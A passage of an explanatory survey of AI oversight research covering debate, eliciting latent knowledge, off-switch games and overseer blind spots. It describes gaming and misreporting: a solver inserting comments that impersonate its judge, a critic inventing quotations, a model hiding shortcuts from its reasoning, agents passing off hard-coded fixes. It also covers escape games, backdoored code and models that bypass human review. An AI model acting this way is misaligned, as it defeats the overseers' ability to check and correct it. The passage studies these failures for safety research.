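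Wei Dai proposed giving a low rating to any action whose rationale the overseer cannot follow. Christiano replied that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and that an agent barred from taking such actions would lose out to less restricted competitors. He also doubted that actions divide neatly into those the overseer understands and those it doesn't, since any action can have consequences that nobody foresees.

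Wei Dai then asked whether the overseer could study the agent's training data. Christiano thought this was a reason for hope but not a solution, because an overseer with the same data may not find the complicated regularities an agent can learn from it.

Wei Dai's harder objection to answer is that people also repeat what has worked before without knowing why. Someone with an imperfect attack detector might try several defences and keep whichever one stopped the alarms, even if it only blinded the detector. Christiano accepted that an overseer who relies on past success runs the same risk even when judging actions in advance. An agent in training seems to differ mainly in scale, since it tries far more actions than a person does and keeps whatever fools the detector most reliably.

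Wei Dai also asked whether informed oversight was another name for the problem of training agents out of catastrophic failures or an approach to it, and if it was an approach, how it differed from research on making AI systems transparent. Christiano defined informed oversight as the ability to work out everything the agent knows about how good an action is. Overseers need this to set rewards and to search for inputs that make an agent behave unacceptably. Christiano thought the solution might not look like existing transparency methods. Informed oversight also doesn't require fully understanding the agent. In another exchange, he gave the example of linear regression, which is much easier than designing a linear model by hand but probably involves no knowledge that the user lacks.

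### Oversight across capability gaps

Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people or weaker models supervise stronger ones. Engels, Baek and colleagues (*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, 2025) measured how the success of oversight depends on the gap in ability between the overseer and the model it supervises. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from escaping oversight. For each game, they fitted separate ratings for the two roles and related them to each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which a player rated 400 points below an opponent wins about one game in eleven.

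They then estimated how often oversight would succeed when the target model's general rating is 400 points above the first Guard's. The estimates allow for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the next Guard. Every step has to succeed, and the estimates use the number of steps that makes overall success most likely in each game.

| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success |
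|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the one secret enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is little better than the figures for the other games, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. Backdoor Code is the closest to Christiano's problem, since the Guard can read the whole program. In Mafia, the villagers lack evidence as well as understanding, because the enemy acts in secret.

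More capable Houdinis did better at Backdoor Code only because more of their backdoors worked. Among working backdoors, those written by stronger models were no more likely to fool the Guard. The low estimate for this game therefore partly reflects the Houdinis' programming skill, which makes it a weaker measure of how well an overseer understands a smarter agent's code. Engels and colleagues also note that they prompted the models to be deceptive and that the models' backdoors were often obvious to humans.

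In newer tests, an overseer's performance depends on more than its general ability. *ReplayRCA* (2026) compared five models that supervised another agent during its work and could intervene at checkpoints. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest net score, +29.1 points, followed by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open-weight model, with +27.5. These two also reasoned the most, averaging 5,906 and 8,660 tokens (word fragments) per check, compared with 1,008 for GPT-6.1 Sol at its highest effort setting. This fits the idea that an overseer can tell fewer situations apart when its reasoning is limited. But only 3 of the 10 pairwise differences between models were statistically significant, and nobody varied the amount of reasoning while keeping the model fixed.

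A weak overseer may also do better with an easier job. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) has weak models criticize a stronger model's answers instead of labelling or judging them, and reports that the criticism improves the stronger model during training and in use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds progress on scalable oversight protocols in limited settings, but no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

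### Research that reviewers approve but cannot check

AI companies hope to have agents do much of the research on making later agents safe. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, even if no agent tries to sabotage the work. It says the research includes many tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. For these tasks, a reviewer's approval does not indicate that the work is correct.

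One such task is deciding what an experiment on a weaker model implies about a stronger one. Another is combining pieces of evidence that may share a mistake. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new agent is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). Suppose the odds of scheming start out even and each paper halves them. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose the papers all rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false, they would have reached the same results whether or not the agent schemes. The probability then falls only to about 9%.

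People make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' mistakes to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents may also make mistakes that don't resemble human ones, or use arguments that no human can follow. In most sciences, later work exposes earlier errors, but here people might discover the error only after a company has deployed a dangerous system.

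This argument is about future research, and Bowkis and colleagues say that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch. They also leave open how much breaking a hard judgment into easier ones would help. Xu gives a small example of the danger and a remedy. Two leading language models reviewed an early version of the leak benchmark and approved all 40 of its scenarios. A two-line statistical test then showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a monitor could beat chance without understanding the exchange. Correcting this flaw overturned three of Xu's findings.

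## Getting the missing information from the agent

If the agent knows something the overseer can't see, the overseer can ask about it. How useful the answer is depends on what the agent wants. An agent that shares the overseer's goals has no reason to lie, but what it knows may still not affect the decision.

### A request for review that the operator misreads

Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot that proposes to grab an item from a high shelf at speed. The robot's sensors show whether the shelf bracket is sound, which the operator can't tell from the floor. The grab is worth 430 to both of them if the bracket is sound and −840 if it is broken. The robot can act at once, without anyone being able to stop it, or ask for a review, which reduces the payoff by 100. In a review, the operator either allows the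 grab or cancels it for a value of 0.

The operator knows the bracket has a 30% chance of being broken and so expects the grab to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49. An operator who treats a request for review as routine keeps this estimate and allows the grab. The robot can predict this, so asking would only waste 100. It acts at once, and the stack will probably fall.

Now suppose the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only when the bracket is broken. A request then raises the operator's estimate of the probability of the hazard from 30% to 100%, and the operator cancels.

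The two cases have different thresholds. An operator who learns nothing from the request cancels only if the chance of a hazard, q, was already above

q\* = 430 / (430 + 840) ≈ 0.34.

When the request is a credible sign of danger, q no longer matters, because the robot asks only if the hazard is real. What matters is whether this operator would want to cancel. The robot is unsure of that, since some operators would accept the grab even with a broken bracket. If b is the probability that the operator would cancel, asking saves 840 with probability b and always costs 100, so it is worthwhile when

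b > b\* = 100 / 840 ≈ 0.12.

Tong sets b at 0.5, which makes the average gain from credible requests 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 per proposal. Whenever b is above 0.12 and q is at most 0.34, the robot knows about a harm that a review could prevent, but the harm still happens.

The signal doesn't have to be perfect. If the robot also asks about a share x of the sound brackets, the operator should still cancel as long as 0.3 × 840 is more than 0.7x × 430, which means x is below about 84%. But each needless cancellation loses a good grab, and a robot that asks every time gives the operator no information. Tong suggests designing the interface to keep requests scarce.

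Repetition can also solve the problem, though it may take an accident. If the robot's proposals stay hazardous and the operator keeps allowing them, 90% of the grabs end in an accident that never happens with a sound bracket, so the operator usually learns the truth after one accident. The robot could instead keep asking. If the operator takes each request into account only from the next round on, asking is better than never asking when b is above b\*/γ, where γ is the discount factor. Tong leaves open how best to combine the two approaches.

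### A guarantee about acting without asking

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies the same choices over a sequence of steps. At each step, the agent decides whether to act or ask, and the human simultaneously decides whether to trust the agent or oversee it. Overman and Bayati prove that if the agent gains by switching from asking to acting in one state, the switch cannot make the human worse off.

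The proof needs two assumptions. The first is that the game is a Markov potential game, in which each player's value is the sum of a shared function Φ and a term that the player's own policy cannot affect:

V_agent = Φ + U_agent(human's policy), and V_human = Φ + U_human(agent's policy).

The second assumption, called the ask-burden assumption, is that U_human does not fall when the agent switches from asking to acting. If the agent gains by switching, Φ must have increased, because U_agent hasn't changed. The human gets the same increase in Φ and loses nothing from U_human.

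Designers can meet both assumptions by giving the two players the same reward, but the guarantee is then nearly a tautology. It also compares acting only with asking a human who behaves as they do now. If the operator ignores requests, the warehouse robot saves both sides 100 by not asking. The switch from asking to acting is therefore harmless by the theorem's definition, but the stack still falls. This failure cannot arise in Overman and Bayati's model, because the model includes no private information about the proposal.

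The guarantee weakens quickly when the players' rewards differ. If each player's reward is within κ of a common reward, the human can lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ) from a switch that benefits the agent. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 40.

In a simulated grid with lava, two learning programs in these roles reduced unsafe moves from about 15% to zero, and ended up asking and overseeing on about 28% of steps. Overman and Bayati also tested 144 scenarios in which an assistant uses tools such as email and smart locks. A program again played the human, this time a language model, so the results show that two models can learn to coordinate, but not that people would respond the same way.

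### When a helpful agent should not wait

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) is an earlier and simpler model. A robot can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide whether it may act. If the human is rational and knows everything the robot knows, the robot never does better by bypassing the human. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption about what the human knows but still gives the human and the robot the same payoffs.

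In their main example, a human wants an assistant to delete some files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the assistant has a script that works on only one version. The human knows the version and the assistant knows which script it has. All four combinations of version and script are equally likely, and not running the script is worth 0.

| | Script for 1.0 | Script for 2.0 |
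|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, a human with version 1.0 expects a payoff of −1 and refuses, while a human with version 2.0 expects 2 and agrees, so the average payoff is 1. If the assistant instead runs the 1.0 script without asking and waits only when it has the 2.0 script, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Garber and colleagues show that no other pair of policies does as well. The assistant in this pair bypasses a perfectly rational human whose goals it shares, and sometimes runs the wrong script as a result.

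A single message would remove the need for this. If the assistant can first tell the human which script it has, the human can make every decision, and the average rises to 2.

The general result uses garblings, as in Blackwell's theorem. If the agent's observation is a garbling of the human's, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the agent always waits. If the human's observation is a garbling of the agent's, there is an optimal pair in which the agent never waits. An agent that knows everything the human knows therefore gains nothing by waiting. This is a problem for anyone who wants an off switch as a safeguard, because the result assumes shared goals, and an off switch matters most when the goals may differ.

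Between these extremes, a better-informed human does not always get more deference. In a variant with three versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always waits if the human sees only the first digit, for an average payoff of 1. If the human sees the full version number, the assistant does best by running one of its two scripts without asking. The average payoff is then 4/3, compared with 7/6 if the assistant still always waited. More information never lowers the payoff under the best pair of policies, but it can make the assistant wait more or less. A less informed agent may also wait less.

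More communication can have the same effect if the agent still cannot describe everything it saw. Garber and colleagues construct games in which adding one possible message takes the agent from always waiting to almost never waiting.

All of this assumes that the human draws the right conclusion when the agent waits. If the human ignores what waiting implies, like the operator who treats requests as routine, giving the human better information can even lower the payoff. The model also assumes that waiting does not itself lower the payoff and that the game lasts one round. Garber and colleagues leave open how often games like their examples occur in practice.

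### What the agent knows and what the overseer would believe

If the agent does not share the overseer's goals, the overseer has to train it to answer questions honestly. In a 2021 report, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called this problem eliciting latent knowledge. The aim is a training method that makes a model report what it knows, including facts its trainers cannot check.

Suppose a company trains its coding agent to answer the question "Did this change fix the bug?" Reviewers read the code carefully and supply the correct answers for training. The 2021 report contrasts two reporters that this training could produce: a direct translator, which gives the answer the model itself believes, and a human simulator, which gives the answer a human judge would reach from the available evidence.

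| Change | What the agent knows | What the reviewer would conclude | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real fix | Fixed | Fixed | Yes |
| Crude hard-coding | Not fixed | Not fixed | Yes |
| Well-hidden hard-coding | Not fixed | Fixed | No |

The translator answers from the second column and the simulator from the third. They agree on every training example, so both score perfectly, and they differ only where the company most needs the answer. More examples of the same kind don't help, because the simulator is also right about any change that the reviewer can label correctly. The two reporters share a cell, in the sense used for situations, because the company sees only their answers on the training data.

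*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this in two theorems. It defines an honest answer as the one the agent considers most probable, and an evaluation simulator as an agent that gives the evaluator's best guess. The first theorem states that if evaluators make mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict, any agent that earns the highest possible reward is the simulator. For example, if reviewers predictably mislabel 2 of every 100 changes, an honest agent that is always right agrees with 98 of the labels, while the simulator agrees with all 100.

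The second theorem applies even if every label is correct. If the evaluator would make mistakes on some cases outside the training data, and the training method favours none of the agents that do equally well in training, then training may produce the simulator. The theorem gives no probability for this. Real training methods do find some solutions more easily than others, but nobody knows whether they favour the translator.

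This doesn't rule out methods that use the model's internal activity as well as its answers. Such methods may work because models often hold knowledge that they don't express. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites evidence from 2022 that models can estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that patterns in their internal activity track the truth of statements even when nobody has labelled the statements. But a pattern that separates true from false statements only in cases people can check might represent what people would believe rather than what is true.

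*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* also proposes training a model under oversight of varying quality, telling it how good the oversight is each time, and later asking for the answer an ideal evaluator would approve. But no ideal evaluator appears in the training data, so a model that treats "ideal" as "the best evaluator seen so far" would fit the data just as well as one that interprets the word as intended.

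The problem is still open in 2026. Friedl and colleagues offer no solution, and their theorems cover an easy version of it, in which the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables. An advanced model may have concepts that don't correspond to any human question.

### What a debate can bring out

Debate gives a second agent a reason to expose the first one's false answers. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018, hoping that lying would be harder than exposing a lie. Two equally capable models argue for opposite answers, a less informed judge picks a winner, and each model is rewarded for winning.

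Suppose one debater always argues for merging a change and the other for rejecting it, and the judge can't check anything they say. Whatever rule the judge uses, the debaters play the same zero-sum game whether the fix is real or hard-coded, because the possible statements and payoffs are identical. A finite zero-sum game has a single value, so if both debaters play optimally, the judge merges with the same probability in both situations. Debate can distinguish the two situations only if a debater can make a move in one that is impossible in the other. For example, if the outputs are hard-coded, the second debater can name an input on which the program fails, which the judge can then run, but no such input exists if the fix is real.

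### Judges who could not read the text

The best-known early experiment gave the debaters a move of this kind. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Debaters could quote the story, and a tool marked each quotation that matched the text. The paper compared debate with "consultancy", in which one model argues for an answer and the judge can question the model. The consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time.

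| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Able to read the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | About 89% or more |

Choosing the most persuasive of several possible arguments made judges more accurate in debates and less accurate with a single consultant. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) mentions a likely reason, which is that human consultants in an earlier experiment caused many of the judges' errors by obscuring the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent can respond by quoting the missing passage.

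*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, with language models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on all of them, though consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant is wrong half of the time. On the reading tasks, debate also beat a judge who answered without the article, but not a judge who could read it. An overseer who can get the source should therefore probably read it before organizing a debate. On tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, such as mathematics and logic, debate had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone.

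Kenton and colleagues also let the models choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how people use them. A lone consultant then convinced judges equally often whether its answer was right or wrong. When the consultant faced an opponent, judges accepted right answers slightly less often but rejected wrong ones much more often.

### Judges who could see the whole problem

When the judge has all the evidence, a debate has to make up for the judge's lack of understanding, as in the informed oversight problem. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solves programming or logic problems, a critic agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is right. The table shows how much adding the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions.

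| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three pairings that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarized the critic's claims without checking them. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings can't establish a general rule. Further rounds of argument produced no measurable improvement, so a single critique may be enough.

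People may gain more from debate than models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological topic, before and after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their human experiments had 507 participants in total.

| Judge | Method | Before | After |
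|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The researchers selected judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic, which left debate plenty to correct. Even so, 57.6% is not far above the 50% that guessing would give. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions the debate had not covered, but that rise, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 was not significant either. Both model judges are also much less capable than current models.

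### Arguments too long to check

In theory, debate can do more than these experiments have found. The theory treats debate as a kind of interactive proof, in which a limited judge can verify a claim that would take far too much work to settle alone. The debaters break the claim into smaller ones and argue over one disputed piece, until the judge can check what remains. Elasky and colleagues describe a 2023 result in which an honest debater needs only a moderate amount of computing, and a dishonest one gains nothing from having exponentially more.

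A dishonest debater can get around the original method by hiding a flaw among many claims. Suppose a false conclusion rests on 1,000 hard claims, one of which is wrong. The honest debater may know that there is a flaw but be unable to locate it, so challenging one claim at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the error. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes debate so that the honest debater doesn't have to find the flaw in an argument. One debater, the prover, breaks the problem into claims. The other, the estimator, only assigns each claim a probability. The prover must then pick a probability to dispute and state whether it is too high or too low. Small doubts about individual claims can add up to a large doubt about the whole argument. If the estimator assigns 99.9% to each of 1,000 independent claims,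 the chance that all of them are true is only about 37%.

The same arithmetic would defeat a correct argument with 1,000 steps. So the method needs a stability condition, roughly that small changes in the claims' probabilities don't overturn the conclusion. Without it, an honest estimator can still defeat a false argument, but an honest prover may be unable to win with a correct one. Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments.

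An overseer may also want more than honesty from debaters. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters who are honest and follow the rules can still disclose undesirable information through the transcript.

### Training with a critic

Most of these experiments used debate only to help a judge decide. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used it to train a model on mathematics problems. A weaker model judged each solution, with or without a critique. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. One model learned to be both solver and critic. Except in a comparison run, the researchers used the true answers only to measure accuracy.

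| Source of reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The difference in peak accuracy is small, but the runs diverged afterwards. Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained them. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. This matters when nobody has the true answers, because then nobody can tell when to stop training.

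The critic also exploited weaknesses in the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured longer critiques. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also prevents the critic from fully explaining a subtle error. When they weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations and the judge often accepted them as real. Letting the solver reply partly offset this.

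In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to train the critic, and it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately. When they instead rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were hard to change or too noisy to learn from.

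## Discovering that a view is too coarse and adding observers

A reviewer who cannot tell a real fix from a hard-coded one gets no warning of this limitation, because the records look the same as they would if every fix were real. The reviewer therefore needs another way to discover the problem.

### Why an overseer cannot find its own blind spot

Mahran derives this limit from the lemma that anything an overseer computes from its observations is the same throughout a cell. Let g be any procedure that the overseer applies to an observation, so that the result in situation s is f(s) = g(O(s)). If O(s1) = O(s2), then

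f(s1) = g(O(s1)) = g(O(s2)) = f(s2).

The procedure can be a verdict or a check on the verdict, such as asking "Could I be missing something here?" The reviewer gives the same answer for the real fix and the hard-coded one, so the reviewer can't tell them apart by asking. A reviewer may know in general that test results leave things out, but that isn't enough to identify which changes to worry about.

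The argument applies to situations that the overseer views one at a time. Viewing two together is a new situation with its own observation. Someone who can't distinguish two shades of paint on different days may see the difference when the samples are next to each other, and a reviewer who skims code may notice hard-coded outputs when comparing the two versions side by side. The comparison wouldn't help a reviewer who sees only test results, because both versions pass.

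Otherwise, the overseer has to learn about the blind spot from someone who can tell the situations apart. A company could plant hard-coded changes among ordinary ones and count how many its reviewers approve, since whoever planted them knows which ones they are. This test finds only the kinds of hard-coding that someone thought to plant.

A better-informed outsider can also reveal a blind spot, as happened in October 2026. Anthropic had published a risk report with some material removed, and Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the internal version for the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Examples withheld from the public led them to judge Anthropic's monitoring weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers could not have discovered this by rereading the public version, because the examples weren't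 in it.

The reviewers also had a limited view. They worked only from the internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The terms allowed METR to disclose the redactions, and METR lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what kind of evidence is missing but not its contents.

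### What a passed test shows about the agent

The distinctions an evaluator cannot draw also limit what its tests can show about the agent. If the agent can distinguish every pair of questions that the evaluator can, it can tell which of the evaluator's cells a question belongs to. When the evaluator can grade a test, all the questions in a cell have the same acceptable replies, so the agent can choose one of those. Mahran concludes that such an agent draws enough distinctions to pass any test this evaluator can grade, provided every question has an acceptable reply.

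If the agent treats two questions as the same when they have no acceptable reply in common, it gives both the same reply, and at least one reply is wrong. A perfect score therefore shows that the agent can tell apart every such pair in the test. The agent may also be able to make distinctions that the test doesn't require.

In Mahran's example, a judge reads only the final answer of a worked solution, a digit from 0 to 9. The agent sees a solution and must reply with one that has the same final answer. An agent that checks the reasoning and an agent that ignores it can both score perfectly, and the judge can't tell them apart. An agent that misreads 8 as 3 will fail on one of those digits, even if it is excellent at checking reasoning. So a failure doesn't show that the agent sees less than the judge overall.

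Harder questions don't solve this if the same judge grades them. A judge who also reads the reasoning could require the agent to show that it reads the reasoning too.

An agent that answers at random can pass by luck, but repetition makes this unlikely. If the agent merges two questions that the judge separates, its chance of passing both is at most 1 in 4. If the judge asks each question five times, the chance of passing every time is at most 1 in 1,024. A more serious limitation is that no practical test can include every pair of questions. An agent can also tell questions apart without being able to answer them. For example, a program that copies its input separates all inputs.

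An agent that sees more than its evaluator can act as if it saw less, so a poor score proves that the agent lacks an ability only if the agent is cooperating. AI companies often need to establish that an ability is missing. The first claim in the misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, which is a kind of argument that test scores alone can't support.

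### Certifying a view from data

Huang (2026), in *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy*, asks when a decision-maker can establish from its own records that its view is good enough. Huang calls a view adequate if the lowest expected loss it allows equals the lowest expected loss with the full history. This is true exactly when, in each cell, all situations with nonzero probability share a best action. The prescribing test is the same, except that it also counts situations with zero probability.

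Suppose that in one possible world the agent never hard-codes, so a reviewer who sees only test results has an adequate view. In another, 10% of passing changes are hard-coded. By the bound that limited Xu's monitors, any rule for deciding between the worlds has an error rate of at least (1 − TV)/2 in one of them, where TV is the total variation distance between the records the two worlds produce. If the records contain only test results, and tests pass equally often in both worlds, TV is 0 and the reviewer can do no better than guess at random, however long the records are.

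Huang also calculates how much an outside check could reduce expected loss. Suppose the company must choose a review process for its next T changes, the two worlds are equally likely, and the wrong process adds a loss of r per change in either world. A check that reveals the true world then reduces the expected loss by up to (Tr/2)(1 − TV). For 1,000 changes and r = 0.5, that is 250 if the records look the same in both worlds (TV = 0), and 50 if TV is 0.8.

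The company could instead collect evidence as it works. Suppose it runs monitor A, which flags 80% of hard-coded changes and 20% of good ones. The monitor flags 20% of all passing changes in the clean world and 26% in the other. To reach a small error rate δ, the company needs about ln(1/δ)/d changes, where d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the average evidence from one report. Reaching a 1% error rate takes about 465 changes in the clean world and about 440 in the other. Reaching 0.01% takes twice as many.

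This method requires a complete list of possible worlds and the probability of each observation in each of them. Suppose the company leaves out a third world, in which the agent never hard-codes but has an unusual style that makes the monitor flag 26% of good changes. The flags in this world look just like those from a world with 10% hard-coding, so the company would become more and more confident in the wrong answer. The method can therefore test for a blind spot that someone already suspects, but it can't find one that nobody has thought of.

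### Finding out who is better informed

It may be unclear which of two observers knows more, especially if only one makes decisions. When a reviewer rejects a change that an adviser wanted to merge, nobody finds out what the merge would have done. In *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, Babichenko (2026) studies whether an outsider can still identify the better-informed party from a long record of advice, decisions and results. His main example is a government and its opposition.

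He gives a simple test for choices between a risky option and a safe one with a known payoff. Suppose rejecting is the safe option, merging a good change is worth 1 more than rejecting it, and merging a hard-coded one is worth 5 less. The adviser gives a recommendation before the reviewer decides, and the reviewer scores points as follows.

| Adviser recommends | Reviewer merges a good change | Reviewer merges a hard-coded change | Reviewer rejects |
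|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | −1 | +5 | 0 |
| Rejecting | +1 | −5 | 0 |

The test selects the reviewer if the long-run average score is positive, and otherwise selects the adviser. A better-informed adviser can always recommend the best option given the available information, so the reviewer can't expect to gain points by merging. A better-informed reviewer can gain points by merging whenever the adviser is wrong and rejecting the rest of the time.

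If the reviewer decides first, no test that averages scores in this way can work. An adviser may know that a rejected change was good but can't prove it, because nobody will see the result of merging it.

Even when the test works, it can lead to bad decisions. Suppose that, compared with rejecting everything, the company gains one point for each good change it merges and loses five for each hard-coded one. If 10% of passing changes are hard-coded, merging them all gains an average of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 points per change, so the adviser, who sees only that the tests passed, sensibly recommends merging every time. A reviewer who has read the code is scored on the company's loss, so this better-informed reviewer can win only by harming the company.

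Babichenko also constructs a test that works for any number of options if the two parties choose simultaneously. This test too can reward bad decisions. If everyone knows that one option is worth 9 and the other 1, a decision-maker who wants to pass the test picks the better option only 10% of the time. He proves that with two options and simultaneous choices, no scoring test can both identify the better-informed party and guarantee more than half of the attainable payoff, and choosing at random achieves half.

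These tests assume that one party knows everything the other does, plus something that regularly improves its decisions. But real observers may each know something the other doesn't, as monitors A and C do. The tests also require both parties to care only about being selected. If they instead made the best decisions they could, the record would not show whether following the adviser would have been better.

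### When another observer helps

When several observers share everything they see, two situations look alike to the group only if they look alike to every member. A new observer therefore makes the group's view finer exactly when it can tell apart two situations that none of the others can. Mahran points out that the number of observers doesn't matter in itself.

In the code review example, the reviewer could add a second test run, a person who reads the code changes, or a system log. Suppose this person reliably spots hard-coded outputs but can't tell whether other code works, and the log shows whether the test server was up.

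| What the reviewer sees | Cells | Can prescribe? | Can grade? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test result | {s1, s2}, {s3, s4} | No | No |
| Test result and a rerun while the server is still down | {s1, s2}, {s3, s4} | No | No |
| Test result and log | {s1, s2}, {s3}, {s4} | No | No |
| Test result and reader | {s1}, {s2}, {s3, s4} | Yes | No |
| Test result, reader and log | {s1}, {s2}, {s3}, {s4} | Yes | Yes |

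A rerun separates s4 from s3 only if the server is back in time and the fix is good.

The log doesn't help the reviewer choose the next step, since rerunning was already acceptable after every failure. It does help with grading, because it shows whether the agent was right to reject a change after a failure. A new observer improves the reviewer's prescriptions only if it splits a cell in which no single action is always right.

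Testing observers one at a time can be misleading, because two observers that each seem useless alone may be useful together. Suppose one observer sees the checksum (a short code computed from a file's contents) of the program the reviewers approved, and another sees the checksum of the program the company installed. Neither alone can tell whether somebody swapped the program after approval, but together they can by comparing the two checksums.

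### Why the agent's own account is not enough

An honest agent could tell the reviewer which of the four situations had occurred. But an agent that wants its change merged can describe a hard-coded change in the same words as a real fix. Mahran works out when such an agent can mislead the overseer, assuming that the agent can write anything in its account, all other sources show the truth, and the overseer rejects any set of reports that no single situation could produce. The agent can pass off situation s as situation s′ if and only if every other source gives the same report in both.

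If the test result is the only check, the agent can pass off hard-coded outputs (s2) as a real fix (s1), because the tests pass in both cases. It can also blame a failure caused by wrong code (s3) on the server (s4). It can't pass off wrong code as a real fix, because the tests fail. The reader of the code changes would expose the false claim about the fix, and the log would expose the false claim about the server.

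A longer explanation from the agent would not expose either claim, because the agent controls the explanation too. An opponent in a debate can help because the agent doesn't control what the opponent says. An honest agent's explanation is still useful, for example when the agent uses it to tell the reader which lines to check.

The result depends on two conditions that are easy to miss in practice. Somebody must compare the sources, or a false account will go unnoticed even when the log contradicts it. The agent must also be unable to change the other sources, because if it can edit the log or the tests, they are no more reliable than its own account.

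The reasoning that many models write before answering is a less clear case. The same computation produces the reasoning and the answer, so distorting the reasoning may also change the answer. But training can make the reasoning less informative even if nobody intends this. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

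Anyone who relied on the reasoning alone would have seen a large improvement. Finding the unmentioned shortcuts required evidence from outside the reasoning. Google cites the episode to explain why it does not penalize what models write in their reasoning. It is only one run, but training clearly made the overseer's view coarser.

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute interviewed 25 experts for *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* and identified more than twenty ways current oversight could get worse. They distinguish four things an overseer can examine: a model's internal activity, its written reasoning, its actions and its messages to other AI systems. They found that current methods largely work well for today's systems, but that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because nobody routinely tracks many of the properties these methods rely on.

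### Choosing what to observe

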